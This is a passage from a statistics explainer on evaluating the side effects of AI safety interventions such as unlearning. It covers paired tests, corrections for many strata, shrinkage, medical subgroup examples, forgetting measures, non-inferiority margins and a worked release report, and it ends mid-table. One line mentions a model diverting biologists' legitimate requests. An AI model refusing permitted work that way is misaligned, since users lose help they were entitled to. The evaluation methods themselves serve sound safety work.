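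A paired evaluation does better because a question that is hard before the intervention is usually hard afterwards too. What matters is how many answers change. If the model loses *b* correct answers and gains *c* on a test of *n* questions, then

change in accuracy = (*c* − *b*)/*n*, with a standard error of √(*b* + *c*)/*n* if there is no real effect.

The table gives the 95% margins in points for a model with 70% accuracy.

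| Questions | Unpaired | Paired, 30% of answers change | Paired, 10% of answers change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (smallest MMLU subjects) | ±12.7 | ±10.7 | ±6.2 |
| 166 (virology) | ±9.9 | ±8.3 | ±4.8 |
| 1,534 (professional law) | ±3.2 | ±2.7 | ±1.6 |
| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | ±1.1 | ±0.9 | ±0.5 |

Even with pairing, the smallest subjects are about twelve times less precise than the whole test.

### McNemar's test

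The statistician Quinn McNemar published the standard test for paired results in 1947. It treats each changed answer as a toss of a coin that is fair if the intervention has no net effect. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems. One method solves 8 problems that another gets wrong, and fails on 1 that the other solves. The test uses only these nine problems, because the methods agree on the other 11. In nine tosses of a fair coin, the probability of a split at least that uneven is 20/512, or about 3.9%.

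The same net fall can therefore be strong or weak evidence. If a model loses 9 answers out of 100 and gains 1, its accuracy falls by 8 points and *p* is about 0.02. If it loses 23 and gains 15, accuracy also falls by 8 points, but *p* is about 0.26.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied a one-sided version of the test, which checks only for losses, to models modified to run more efficiently. They calculate that ignoring the pairing would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 for a model with 50% accuracy and 10% of answers changing. In one case, compressing part of Llama 3.1 8B's working memory and calculations lowered accuracy by 0.79 points across several benchmarks (*p* ≈ 0.00002). That precision came from pooling many questions, and a single subject with 100 questions could not provide it.

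Kübler and colleagues also point out that a model's answers can change even when nobody has altered the model. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware, the software and the other requests they are processing, and a tiny difference early in a response can lead to a different answer, even under greedy decoding. A few lost answers are therefore evidence of harm only if the losses clearly outnumber the gains.

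Many models also choose their tokens at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several responses to each question reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, the difference between a model with 50% accuracy and another model would have to be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. With both pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points is enough. Random sampling limits the benefit of pairing alone because it makes the same model inconsistent on the same question.

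### Correcting for many strata

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple comparisons, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 57 subjects the threshold becomes 0.05/57, or about 0.0009, which keeps the probability of even one false alarm below 5%.

False-discovery control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged strata. In Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's 1995 method, the evaluator ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank × 0.05/57. The evaluator then finds the largest *p*-value within its limit and flags that stratum and every stratum with a smaller *p*-value. Here are the five smallest *p*-values from an invented evaluation.

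| Rank | *p*-value | Limit | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0015 | 0.0018 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0090 | 0.0035 | No |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 0.0044 | No |

Without any correction, the evaluator would flag all five. They would flag three with false-discovery control and only one with Bonferroni's correction. The 5% guarantee for false discoveries holds if the tests are independent or have some common kinds of correlation.

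Both corrections make real harm harder to detect, especially in small strata. Suppose ten answers change in a 100-question subject and all ten are losses. The two-sided *p*-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002, which is above Bonferroni's threshold for 57 subjects. With no gains, a subject would need at least 12 losses to count as significant. If the evaluator had named three target-adjacent subjects before the run and tested only those, the threshold would be 0.017, and seven losses with no gains would be enough.

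We can apply this to RMU's apparent damage to Llama 3.1 8B. In computer security, the model got 58 of 100 questions right, against about 80 for the barely changed stand-ins. Even an unpaired test gives a *p*-value of about 0.0005, which remains significant after correcting for all 57 subjects. In the two biology subjects, the model got 188 of 310 right, 11 to 15 fewer than the stand-ins. The unpaired standard error of the difference is about 12 answers, so chance could easily explain the gap. A paired comparison would be more precise, but these totals don't establish whether RMU damaged the model's performance in biology at all.

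The evidence for losses on BBQ's ambiguous questions after training against gender bias also varies in strength. With ten attributes, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005. The loss on physical appearance meets it in all three models, as does Llama's loss on sexual orientation (*p* = 0.003), but Llama's loss on disability status (*p* = 0.011) does not. Counting all 30 combinations of model and attribute lowers the threshold to 0.0017, which only the loss on physical appearance meets. Statisticians have no fixed rule for which tests to count, so evaluators should decide before they see the results.

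### Shrinkage

Corrections for multiple comparisons change which strata an evaluator flags. Shrinkage changes the estimates themselves, by pulling each stratum's result towards the overall result. The less precise the stratum, the stronger the pull:

shrunken change = overall change + *B* × (stratum change − overall change), with *B* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²).

Here *s* is the standard error of the change in the stratum, and *τ* is the standard deviation of the real changes across strata. The evaluator estimates *τ*² by taking the variance of the observed changes and subtracting the average of *s*², which is the variance that chance would produce.

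Suppose accuracy fell by 1 point overall and by 12 points in each of two subjects, and *τ* is 3 points. The first subject has 100 questions and a standard error of 5 points, so *B* is 9/34, or 0.26, and the shrunken fall is 3.9 points. The second has 1,534 questions and a standard error of about 1.3 points, so *B* is 0.85 and the shrunken fall is 10.3 points. If the observed changes vary no more than expected by chance, *τ* is zero and every subject's estimate equals the overall change.

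Shrinkage works well when the evaluator has no reason to expect one stratum to differ from the others, but with side effects there often is a reason. After a developer removes knowledge about viruses, damage is most likely in virology, and shrinking the virology result towards those for history and law could hide the harm the evaluator is looking for. Shrinking it towards results for other subjects close to the removed knowledge would be more sensible.

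### Aspirin and star signs

The ISIS-2 trial (1988) is a famous medical example of how chance can affect subgroup results. It tested a month of daily aspirin in more than 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks. In the first five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 patients assigned to aspirin died of vascular causes (9.4%), compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 assigned to a placebo (11.8%). The odds of vascular death were 23% lower with aspirin, a highly statistically significant difference.

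The investigators then divided the patients by astrological sign, examined all 12, and put the least promising results together (Peto 2011, *Current misconception 3*).

| Birth sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 |
| All others | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin seemed useless for Geminis and Libras but seemed to halve mortality among Capricorns. We should expect roughly this pattern even if aspirin helps everyone equally. With about 150 deaths per sign, a uniform benefit of this size would seem to disappear or reverse in at least one sign slightly more than half the time, and in two or more signs about 18% of the time.

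The trial also found no apparent benefit for patients with diabetes or those who had already had a heart attack. A real difference seems much more plausible for these subgroups than for star signs, but the statistical evidence for one was only about as strong. Peto advises doctors to estimate the benefit in each subgroup from the proportional benefit in the whole trial and to give little weight to the subgroup's own result, which amounts to very strong shrinkage.

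### "Significant here, not there"

An evaluator might find that accuracy fell significantly in one stratum but not in another, and conclude that the intervention harmed only the first. Suppose biology falls by 8 points and chemistry by 5, each with a standard error of 3. The *p*-values are 0.008 and 0.10, so only the fall in biology is significant. But the question is whether the two falls differ from each other, which requires an interaction test:

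*z* = (*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>)/√(*s*<sub>1</sub>² + *s*<sub>2</sub>²) = (8 − 5)/√(3² + 3²) ≈ 0.7

where *d* is the fall in each stratum and *s* its standard error. The *p*-value for the difference is about 0.48, so these results give no reason to think that the intervention affected the two subjects differently.

Doctors made this mistake with aspirin. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial that tested whether aspirin prevented strokes in people who had recently had a mini-stroke (transient ischaemic attack). Only 179 of the 585 patients were women, and the trial showed no benefit for them. The FDA approved this use for men only, and did not include women until 1998. Later trials did not find that aspirin worked differently in women.

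Interaction tests have low power, so they often miss real differences, and a non-significant result is weak evidence that the strata respond alike. If the data are split into two equal halves, the difference between the halves' effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect therefore has only about a 29% chance of detecting a difference of the same size between the halves, and would need four times as many patients to reach 80%. For a stratum of weight *w*, the standard error of the difference between that stratum and the rest is 1/√(*w*(1 − *w*)) times that of the overall effect, which is 4.6 times for a stratum with 5% of the questions.

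Whether an intervention appears to harm one subject more than another can also depend on the scale. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72% in one subject and from 40% to 36% in another, the losses are 8 and 4 percentage points, but each subject has lost a tenth of its correct answers. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance whether to compare absolute or relative changes.

An interaction test can still mislead if researchers choose the strata after seeing the results. In ISIS-2, the odds of death with aspirin were 9% higher for Geminis and Libras and 28% lower for everyone else. An interaction test based on the published standard errors gives a *z* of about 3 and a *p*-value of about 0.003. But there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of 12, and multiplying the *p*-value by 66 to account for this gives about 0.18, which is too high to be convincing.

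### How subgroup claims have fared

*Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues, 2017) examined 117 subgroup claims in the abstracts of 64 trials. A significant interaction test supported only 46 of the claims. Researchers had later tried to confirm just five of those 46, and none of the five attempts found a significant subgroup effect. Five attempts are too few to give a reliable failure rate.

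Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, found similar problems in 379 cancer trials that reported subgroup results. The trials tested 4,148 subgroup effects, but only one trial corrected for the number of tests. In 55 trials, the investigators claimed that a treatment worked differently in different patients, but 29 of those trials reported no interaction test. Trials that failed on their main outcome tested about two more subgroup effects on average, which suggests that some investigators searched for a group in which the treatment worked.

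Sherry and colleagues rated the claims with ICEMAN, the Instrument for assessing the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, describe how they built it from 36 criteria in the medical literature. For a single trial it has five core questions:

- Did the investigators correctly predict the direction of the difference?
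- Does earlier evidence support it?
- Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation?
- Did they test only a few subgroup factors, or correct for the number?
- If the factor is continuous, such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs?

The user then rates the claim's credibility as very low (under 25%), low (25–50%), moderate (51–75%) or high (over 75%), where the percentages are the rough probability that the difference is real. According to the manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020), readers should apply the overall result to every subgroup if credibility is low or very low, and use separate results if it is moderate or high. Of the 101 claims that Sherry and colleagues rated, none had high credibility and only seven had moderate credibility.

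The star-sign result shows why ICEMAN needs more than an interaction test. The result's *p*-value of about 0.003 is below the 0.005 cutoff, so it would get the best of the four answers on the question about chance. But the claim fails badly on whether the effect was predicted and how many comparisons were made.

Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that ICEMAN's thresholds are arbitrary and doubt whether enough replications will ever exist to check its ratings. It was also designed for patients rather than test questions, but most of its criteria carry over easily. For example, a developer who removes knowledge of viruses from a model can predict before the test that virology scores will fall more than history scores.

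### A subgroup effect that held up

Some subgroup effects are real, and ignoring them can lead to deaths. CRASH-2, a large trial in injured patients with serious bleeding, tested tranexamic acid, a drug that slows the breakdown of blood clots. According to *Tranexamic acid in bleeding trauma patients*, the drug lowered the risk of death from bleeding by 15% overall, but it lowered the risk by 28% in patients treated within three hours of injury and raised it by 44% in those treated later. The overall benefit therefore hid harm to a minority of patients, just as cancellation can hide side effects in pooled evaluation results.

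The evidence was much stronger than for star signs. The investigators had specified the time bands in their protocol and had expected early treatment to work better, although the harm from late treatment surprised them. The relative risk of death from bleeding rose with delay, from 0.68 for treatment within an hour to 0.79 between one and three hours and 1.44 after that. The interaction test gave *p* < 0.0001, and the result held when the investigators analysed time as a continuous variable. The ICEMAN manual still gives the claim only moderate credibility, mainly because little earlier evidence supported it.

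More evidence came from the WOMAN trial, which tested the drug in women bleeding heavily after childbirth. *Tranexamic acid for post-partum haemorrhage* reports that treatment within three hours reduced deaths from bleeding by 31% (*p* = 0.008). A significant result in one subgroup doesn't show that the drug's effect differs between subgroups, but Gayet-Ageron, Prieto-Merino and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of treatment delay on the effectiveness and safety of antifibrinolytics*, combined individual data on 40,138 patients and found that each 15-minute delay reduced the survival benefit by about 10%. The World Health Organization now recommends giving the drug for bleeding after childbirth as soon as possible and never after three hours.

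A stratum can reliably mark where harm occurs without being its cause. *Tranexamic acid in bleeding trauma patients*, for example, considers whether late-treated patients differed in some other way that could explain the result, such as having more head injuries.

### Questions the model used to get right

Evaluators can also create apparent harm through the questions they choose. They might measure forgetting by keeping only the questions the model answered correctly before the intervention and counting how many it still gets right. If the model's responses vary from run to run, it will appear to have forgotten some answers even if the intervention had no effect.

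Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. On half of them, the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly each time, and on the other half, a 30% chance. An evaluator runs the test twice without changing the model.

| First run | Questions | Correct on second run | Wrong on second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 450 (75.0%) | 150 (25.0%) |
| Wrong | 400 | 150 (37.5%) | 250 (62.5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 600 (60.0%) | 400 (40.0%) |

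The model's accuracy is 60% both times, but if the evaluator looks only at the 600 questions it first got right, the model seems to have forgotten a quarter of what it knew. This is regression to the mean. The model was lucky on some of the harder questions the first time, and it gets 150 of the 600 wrong the next time. If the evaluator looks only at the 400 questions it first got wrong, the model seems to have learned the answers to 150 of them.

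If an unchanged model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly and is asked it twice, it answers correctly and then wrongly with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Averaged over all questions, this is the share of answers that the model will appear to forget. That share is zero only if the model always gets each question right or always gets it wrong, and it can be as high as 25%.

McNemar's test is still valid here, because random variation adds equally to the expected losses and gains and leaves the expected net change at zero. The individual counts are harder to interpret. A loss of 115 answers and a gain of 114 in 1,000 doesn't show that the intervention rearranged the model's knowledge, because the unchanged model in this example would lose and gain even more.

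The same thing happens to strata picked because they changed a lot. If an evaluator picks the ten subjects with the largest falls, a second test will probably show smaller falls in those subjects.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is a control run, in which the evaluator tests the unchanged model again under the same conditions. If the altered model gets 190 of the 600 answers wrong and the unchanged model gets 150 wrong, only the extra 40 are evidence of forgetting. Under greedy decoding, the unchanged model will give nearly the same answers both times, so a repeat run is not much use. A better control in that case would be a harmless change of similar size, such as steering in a random direction, because any disturbance can flip borderline answers.

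Another remedy is to use one run to select the questions and a separate run to measure the starting score. In the example, the model's accuracy on the 600 selected questions would be 75% in the second run, and an intervention that did nothing would leave it at about 75%.

*Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies language models from their one-word answers, uses a similar safeguard. The researchers choose the most informative questions using half of each model's samples and score them on the other half, then swap the halves. With ten questions, the chosen sets score 81.1% and random sets 67.5%, so the advantage holds on fresh samples. But only four of the first ten questions chosen are the same in both halves. An evaluator who picks the ten "most damaged" questions or subjects from one run should expect a similarly unstable list.

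Repeated sampling gives an estimate of *p* for each question before and after the intervention. A question that goes from ten correct answers out of ten to none has almost certainly changed, while a drop from seven to five is weak evidence of a change. Keeping only the questions with perfect scores does not remove the problem. In the example, a question with ten correct answers out of ten almost certainly has a 90% chance of success, so the model will miss about 10% of such questions on the next run. Comparing averages over all the questions avoids selection.

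### Measuring forgetting at scale

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measures forgetting question by question. It studies ordinary post-training meant to make a trained model better at following instructions or reasoning, not safety interventions. The paper argues that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another, so gains should not cancel out losses in an average. It therefore counts answers that go from correct to wrong (forgetting) separately from those that go from wrong to correct (backward transfer).

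Almost 30 comparisons of a model before and after training covered 12 benchmarks with close to 100 subdomains. Further training on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting and brought few gains elsewhere. Instruction training also caused low to moderate forgetting, which was greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge, but it produced substantial gains in mathematics. Training base models to reason produced a similar pattern with larger gains. In models that had already had instruction training, a small amount of reasoning training changed little, and larger amounts had mixed effects. Averaging the parameters of the old and new models did not reliably prevent forgetting.

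Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in how models answered. Some models trained on code put their answers inside a program or gave a number instead of an option's letter. Harmon and colleagues therefore note that a model can score as having forgotten something it still knows, because the test failed to elicit it.

Their measure also includes a correction for guessing. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among *k* options. If its accuracy is *a* before training and *a*′ afterwards, the share of questions it gets right by luck beforehand is (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1), and the correction is

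forgetting due to chance = (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*′).

They give the example of a four-option test on which accuracy drops from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. They state that about 6% remains after the correction, but their formula gives

0.20/3 × 0.30 = 0.02,

which leaves 8%.

The formula also seems to correct too little for chance. It multiplies the share of lucky answers by the model's error rate on the whole test, which is 30% after training. But the model got those questions right by guessing, and if it is still guessing after training, it will get 75% of them wrong. Chance would then account for 0.20/3 × 0.75, or 5% of all questions, and real forgetting for only another 5%.

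Random sampling also breaks the assumption Harmon and colleagues make, which rules out wrong answers to questions whose answers the model has learned. They generated responses at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some randomness in the choice of tokens, so such errors can occur. For the unchanged model with 90% and 30% chances of success, raw forgetting is 15% of all questions. With four options, the formula removes 5.3 points, so the model still appears to have forgotten the answers to 9.7% of the questions and learned the answers to just as many others.

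Harmon and colleagues' results suggest that this false forgetting was small for at least some models. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model given further reasoning training, showed very little forgetting or backward transfer. The researchers suspect that the training had barely changed it, so it works as a rough control run. Larger models generally forgot less, but part of that trend could come from smaller models answering less consistently. Running each original model twice would show how much of the trend is due to inconsistent answers.

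## When the pooled or the stratified result should decide

A developer with one pooled result and a dozen stratified ones still has to make a single decision, which is whether to release the changed model. If the strata decide, a bad enough result in one of them blocks the release even when the pooled result is good. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Gains in other strata do not make up for the loss.
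2. The evaluator chose the stratum before seeing the results.
3. The test measures the change in that stratum precisely enough.
4. The loss matters to someone.

### The case for the strata

In an average, gains offset losses. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that gets all 90 cases from group A right and all 10 from group B wrong. Its 90% accuracy doesn't help the people in group B. The paper therefore recommends disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for different groups of people. Harmon and colleagues apply the same idea to facts when they argue that knowing one president does not make up for forgetting another.

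One objection is that gains can make up for losses. A student who uses a model for every subject is better off if it loses one biology answer and gains two equally useful history answers. But this only applies when the same person gets both. If biologists bear the losses and historians get the gains, the average doesn't describe either group's experience. The premise therefore holds for some strata and not for others, so the evaluator needs to know who uses the model for what.

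Choosing strata in advance protects against false alarms, but nobody can list every place where damage might appear. The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains had to look through the errors first. Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible problems, from confirmatory ones, which test a clear hypothesis, and they consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory. An evaluator can use both kinds. A surprising loss in an unplanned stratum is a good reason to delay a release, write new questions of the same kind and test again, and the decision should then rest on the new results.

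Requiring precise results could leave small groups unprotected, because a stratum with 40 questions will almost never give one, and a developer could avoid bad news by writing very few questions. The developer should therefore have to show that no large loss occurred, so that a small test counts against the release. Evaluators can also write more questions for a small stratum without giving it too much influence on the pooled result. For example, they can write 400 questions for a stratum that makes up 5% of use, then give it a weight of 5%. The extra questions cost money, and for rare languages or specialities they may cost a lot.

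Deciding which strata matter is harder. Every stratum matters to someone, so under the fourth premise every small group could have a veto. To make the premise useful, the evaluator has to say who would be affected and how large a loss would change what they can do. The biologists whose requests Claude Fable 5 diverted are an easy case. Barocas and colleagues note that evaluators often choose groups that are already disadvantaged, because poor performance may add to existing injustices. No statistical method can make this choice, but a developer who publishes the list of strata before the test lets others dispute it.

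### When differences between groups mislead

A model that performs differently across groups is not necessarily faulty. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will usually perform differently in groups that differ from each other. Suppose a program uses each patient's true risk of a disease to predict who will develop it. Each patient's risk is either 5% or 95% in one group, and either 40% or 60% in the other. If the program predicts the more likely outcome for each patient, it will be right 95% of the time in the first group and 60% of the time in the second, and no program could do better with the same information.

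Comparing a model before and after an intervention avoids much of this problem, because each stratum has its own starting score. But the size of the fall can still depend on something other than the subject. Suppose an intervention lowers scores by 10 points on hard questions and 2 points on easy ones, whatever the subject. If three quarters of the biology questions but only one quarter of the history questions are hard, biology falls by 8 points and history by 4.

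For cases like this, Pfohl and colleagues suggest adding a controlled evaluation:

difference = result in the group − result in the whole population, reweighted to the group's mix

If the whole test had biology's mix of hard and easy questions, its score would also fall by 8 points. No difference remains after controlling for difficulty, so difficulty explains why biology did worse. That helps a developer find the cause, but biologists still get a model that scores 8 points lower on their subject. The decision about whether the loss is acceptable should rest on the uncontrolled figure.

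Pfohl and colleagues warn that controlled evaluation can make a poor model look better than it is. Reweighting hides poor performance on hard questions whether the questions are unavoidably difficult or the developers trained the model on too few of them. If the test data are a biased selection, both the controlled and the ordinary comparison may be invalid without assumptions about how the selection happened.

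### The case for the pooled result

The argument for the pooled result has two premises: its weights match how people use the model, and it is the more precise estimate.

A benchmark's weights often don't match how people use the model. Nobody chose MMLU's weights to match anyone's use, for example. A developer with usage records from before the intervention can correct this by reweighting the results. But even correct usage weights reflect only how often people ask something, not how much the answer matters, so a question about a drug dose counts as much as one about a film.

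The pooled change can be a better estimate than the stratified one even for a single subject, such as virology, because it is more precise. If 10% of answers change, the standard error is about 3.2 points for a subject with 100 questions and less than 0.3 for all of MMLU. The pooled change will therefore tend to be closer to the subject's true change unless that true change differs from the true average by more than about 3 points. Like shrinkage, the pooled result is a sensible default for strata that nobody had reason to worry about, but a poor guide to target-adjacent ones.

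### Three decision rules

Suppose a developer has three versions of an intervention that all remove the dangerous knowledge equally well. Target-adjacent questions make up 5% of use.

| Version | Change on adjacent questions | Change on all others | Pooled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20.0 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| B | −4.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| C | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

A developer who wants the greatest average benefit will choose A. This is reasonable if the same people ask both kinds of question, but a developer who always maximizes the average would accept a loss of any size in a small enough stratum.

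A developer who wants to protect the worst stratum will choose C, because its largest loss is 1 point, even though C leaves everyone slightly worse off. This rule is also very sensitive to chance. If a test had 57 subjects with 100 questions each and 10% of answers changed, a harmless intervention would appear to lower the score in the worst subject by about 7 points.

The third rule limits the loss in a few named strata and otherwise follows the average. With a limit of 5 points on adjacent questions, the developer will choose B. This rule seems the best of the three for side effects, because it limits losses where damage is likely without letting noisy results in any one subject block a release. But it doesn't protect strata that nobody thought to name.

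The music service Spotify uses a similar rule for product changes. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) divide an experiment's metrics into types, including success metrics, which the change should improve, and guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a set margin. In their example, a change is meant to increase the minutes of music people play, and podcast minutes are a guardrail. The alternative is to combine all the metrics into one overall criterion, but they point out that a good one takes long research and agreement across the company, and that a complicated one can leave experimenters unable to understand their results.

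### Ruling out a loss

The common report that an intervention caused "no significant drop" is not evidence that it did no harm, because the fewer questions a test has, the more likely it is to miss a real drop. Suppose a model loses 7 correct answers and gains 3 on a 100-question subject. Accuracy falls by 4 points, which is not significant under McNemar's test (*p* = 0.34), but the 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of 9.2 points to a gain of 1.2.

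A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the intervention. The evaluator first sets a margin, Δ, the smallest unacceptable loss. The null hypothesis is that the true loss is at least Δ, and the intervention passes only if the test rejects it. At the one-sided 5% level, the lower end of the 90% interval must be above −Δ. With a margin of 5 points, the example fails because a loss of 9.2 points is still plausible.

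If a share *p* of the answers change and the intervention has no net effect, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is

*n* ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × *p*/Δ² ≈ 6.18 × *p*/Δ²

where 1.645 comes from the 5% level and 0.842 from the 80% power. For *p* = 0.10 and Δ = 0.05, this gives about 250 questions.

| Loss to rule out | 5% of answers change | 10% change | 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
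| 5 points | 120 | 250 | 740 |
| 2 points | 770 | 1,500 | 4,600 |
| 1 point | 3,100 | 6,200 | 18,500 |

Each stratum needs this many questions of its own. When 10% of answers change, MMLU's 166 virology questions can rule out a loss of about 6 points, and 100 questions in a subject can rule out a loss of about 8 points. MMLU therefore can't show that no subject lost more than 1 point.

Schultzberg and colleagues show that testing several guardrails at once requires no correction to the significance level for multiple comparisons if every guardrail must pass. An evaluator can approve a harmful change only if it passes the guardrail it actually harmed, and the probability of that is at most 5% however many other guardrails there are. A harmless change, however, has more chances to fail. With five independent guardrails and 80% power for each, it would pass all five only 33% of the time. To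 guarantee 80% power overall, each guardrail needs 96% power, which raises the number of questions needed from 250 to about 460.

### Safety scores inside other software

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) used a two-sided version of this test, called an equivalence test, to find out whether models' safety scores change when developers add a scaffold, the surrounding software that makes a model part of a larger system. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first copy may revise it. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the answers. Most scaffolds are not safety interventions, but the multi-agent one comes close because its critic looks for biased and unsafe answers.

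Six models answered questions in four configurations, directly and through each of the three scaffolds. The questions came from BBQ, TruthfulQA, a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, and a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112, excluding empty responses, about 2,000 from the wrong model, and some others. Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypotheses, the main statistical model and a margin of 2 percentage points, chosen as the smallest difference likely to affect a deployment decision. Gringras acknowledges that a fixed margin has different implications at different baselines. A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the number of failures, while a fall from 70% to 68% increases it by a fifteenth.

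Models gave safe responses 75.9% of the time when they answered directly. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this rate by 0.8 points. Both drops were statistically significant but equivalent to no change within the 2-point margin. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure for every 14 queries. The changes on individual benchmarks were very different.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
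|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The multi-agent result is a clear case of cancellation. BBQ supplied just under a third of the responses, so its fall contributed about −2.4 points to the pooled result. TruthfulQA contributed +1.3, sycophancy +0.3 and the refusal tests −0.1. The total, about −0.8, is well inside the margin, although BBQ's own fall is nearly four times the margin. Only four of the twelve changes in the table passed the equivalence test on their own.

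BBQ's average also hides a difference between question types. With the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy on disambiguated questions fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while accuracy on ambiguous ones rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The critic seems to have pushed models towards answering "unknown" even when the story gave the answer. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that strongly worded instructions to check for bias had this effect.

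The figure of one extra failure per 14 queries is also wrong for most users of map-reduce. There was about one extra failure per 5 queries on TruthfulQA and one per 12 on BBQ, while failures fell on the refusal tests. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 each lost about 15 points overall, or one extra failure per 6 or 7 queries, while Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro improved slightly. On sycophancy, Opus 4.6 got worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 improved by 18.8, so the pooled change was close to zero.

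Much of the map-reduce loss came from the question format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but the sub-questions almost never included the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA and tested five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none of it for Llama 4. Across the five models, it restored 103 of the 173 safe responses lost under map-reduce, or 60%. The new version also told the models to consider the options, so the missing options may not account for all of that 60%. A company that uses map-reduce this way will still get the lower scores, but they are weak evidence that the models became less safe.

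Gringras repeated the pooled analysis in 18 main versions, varying the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unparseable answers, to check that the result did not depend on one choice of method. Map-reduce lowered safety in all 18, and in 249 of the 256 exploratory versions that included it. This is good evidence that average safety fell, but a company cannot use it to predict what will happen with its own model and its own kind of question.

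Some smaller results did depend on the method. With ReAct, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.6 points worse on the multiple-choice tests when unparseable answers counted as unsafe, and 0.6 points better when Gringras excluded them. In a side experiment, a scoring bug created a false 48-point gap between two commercial scaffolds, and Gringras found the bug only by reading the raw responses. Some published figures have also changed. Gringras's earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported that models scored 16.2 points higher on BBQ when they answered in their own words, but the revised paper gives 4.8. In the post, Gringras also calls the pooled equivalence of the multi-agent scaffold misleading, and the later figures support that.

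Gringras also estimated how reliably a combined safety score would rank the models if the benchmarks and scaffolds were different. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. Gringras concludes that a single combined score should not be the basis for deciding whether to release a model.

### A worked report

Suppose a developer takes a model that hospitals use and removes its knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous. The developer reports that accuracy on 500 questions about this material fell by 34 points (90% interval 30 to 38), which meets the target of at least 20.

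Before the test, the developer names two strata to protect and sets three limits. The intervention passes only if the score falls by less than 5 points on vaccines and infection, less than 3 on other medicine and biology, and less than 2 in the pooled result, weighted by the hospitals' past use. The developer chooses enough questions that a harmless intervention would have at least an 80% chance of meeting all three limits if 10% of answers change. Refusals and unparseable answers count as failures.

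The first table shows what happened to every question, with counts before and after the intervention.

| Stratum | Share of use | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Unparseable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and infection | 5% | 400 | 300 → 276 | 92 → 74 | 6 → 46 | 2 → 4 |
| Other medicine and biology | 25% | 1,200 | 900 → 894 | 282 → 281 | 12 → 18 | 6 → 7 |
| Everything else | 70% | 1,600 | 1,200 → 1,212 | 380 → 367 | 8 → 10 | 12 → 11 |

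The second gives the changes in accuracy. It includes a control run on the unaltered model.

| Stratum | Answers lost, gained | Lost, gained in control run | Change in points (90% interval) | Largest fall allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and infection | 42, 18 | 15, 16 | −6.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) | 5 | Fail |
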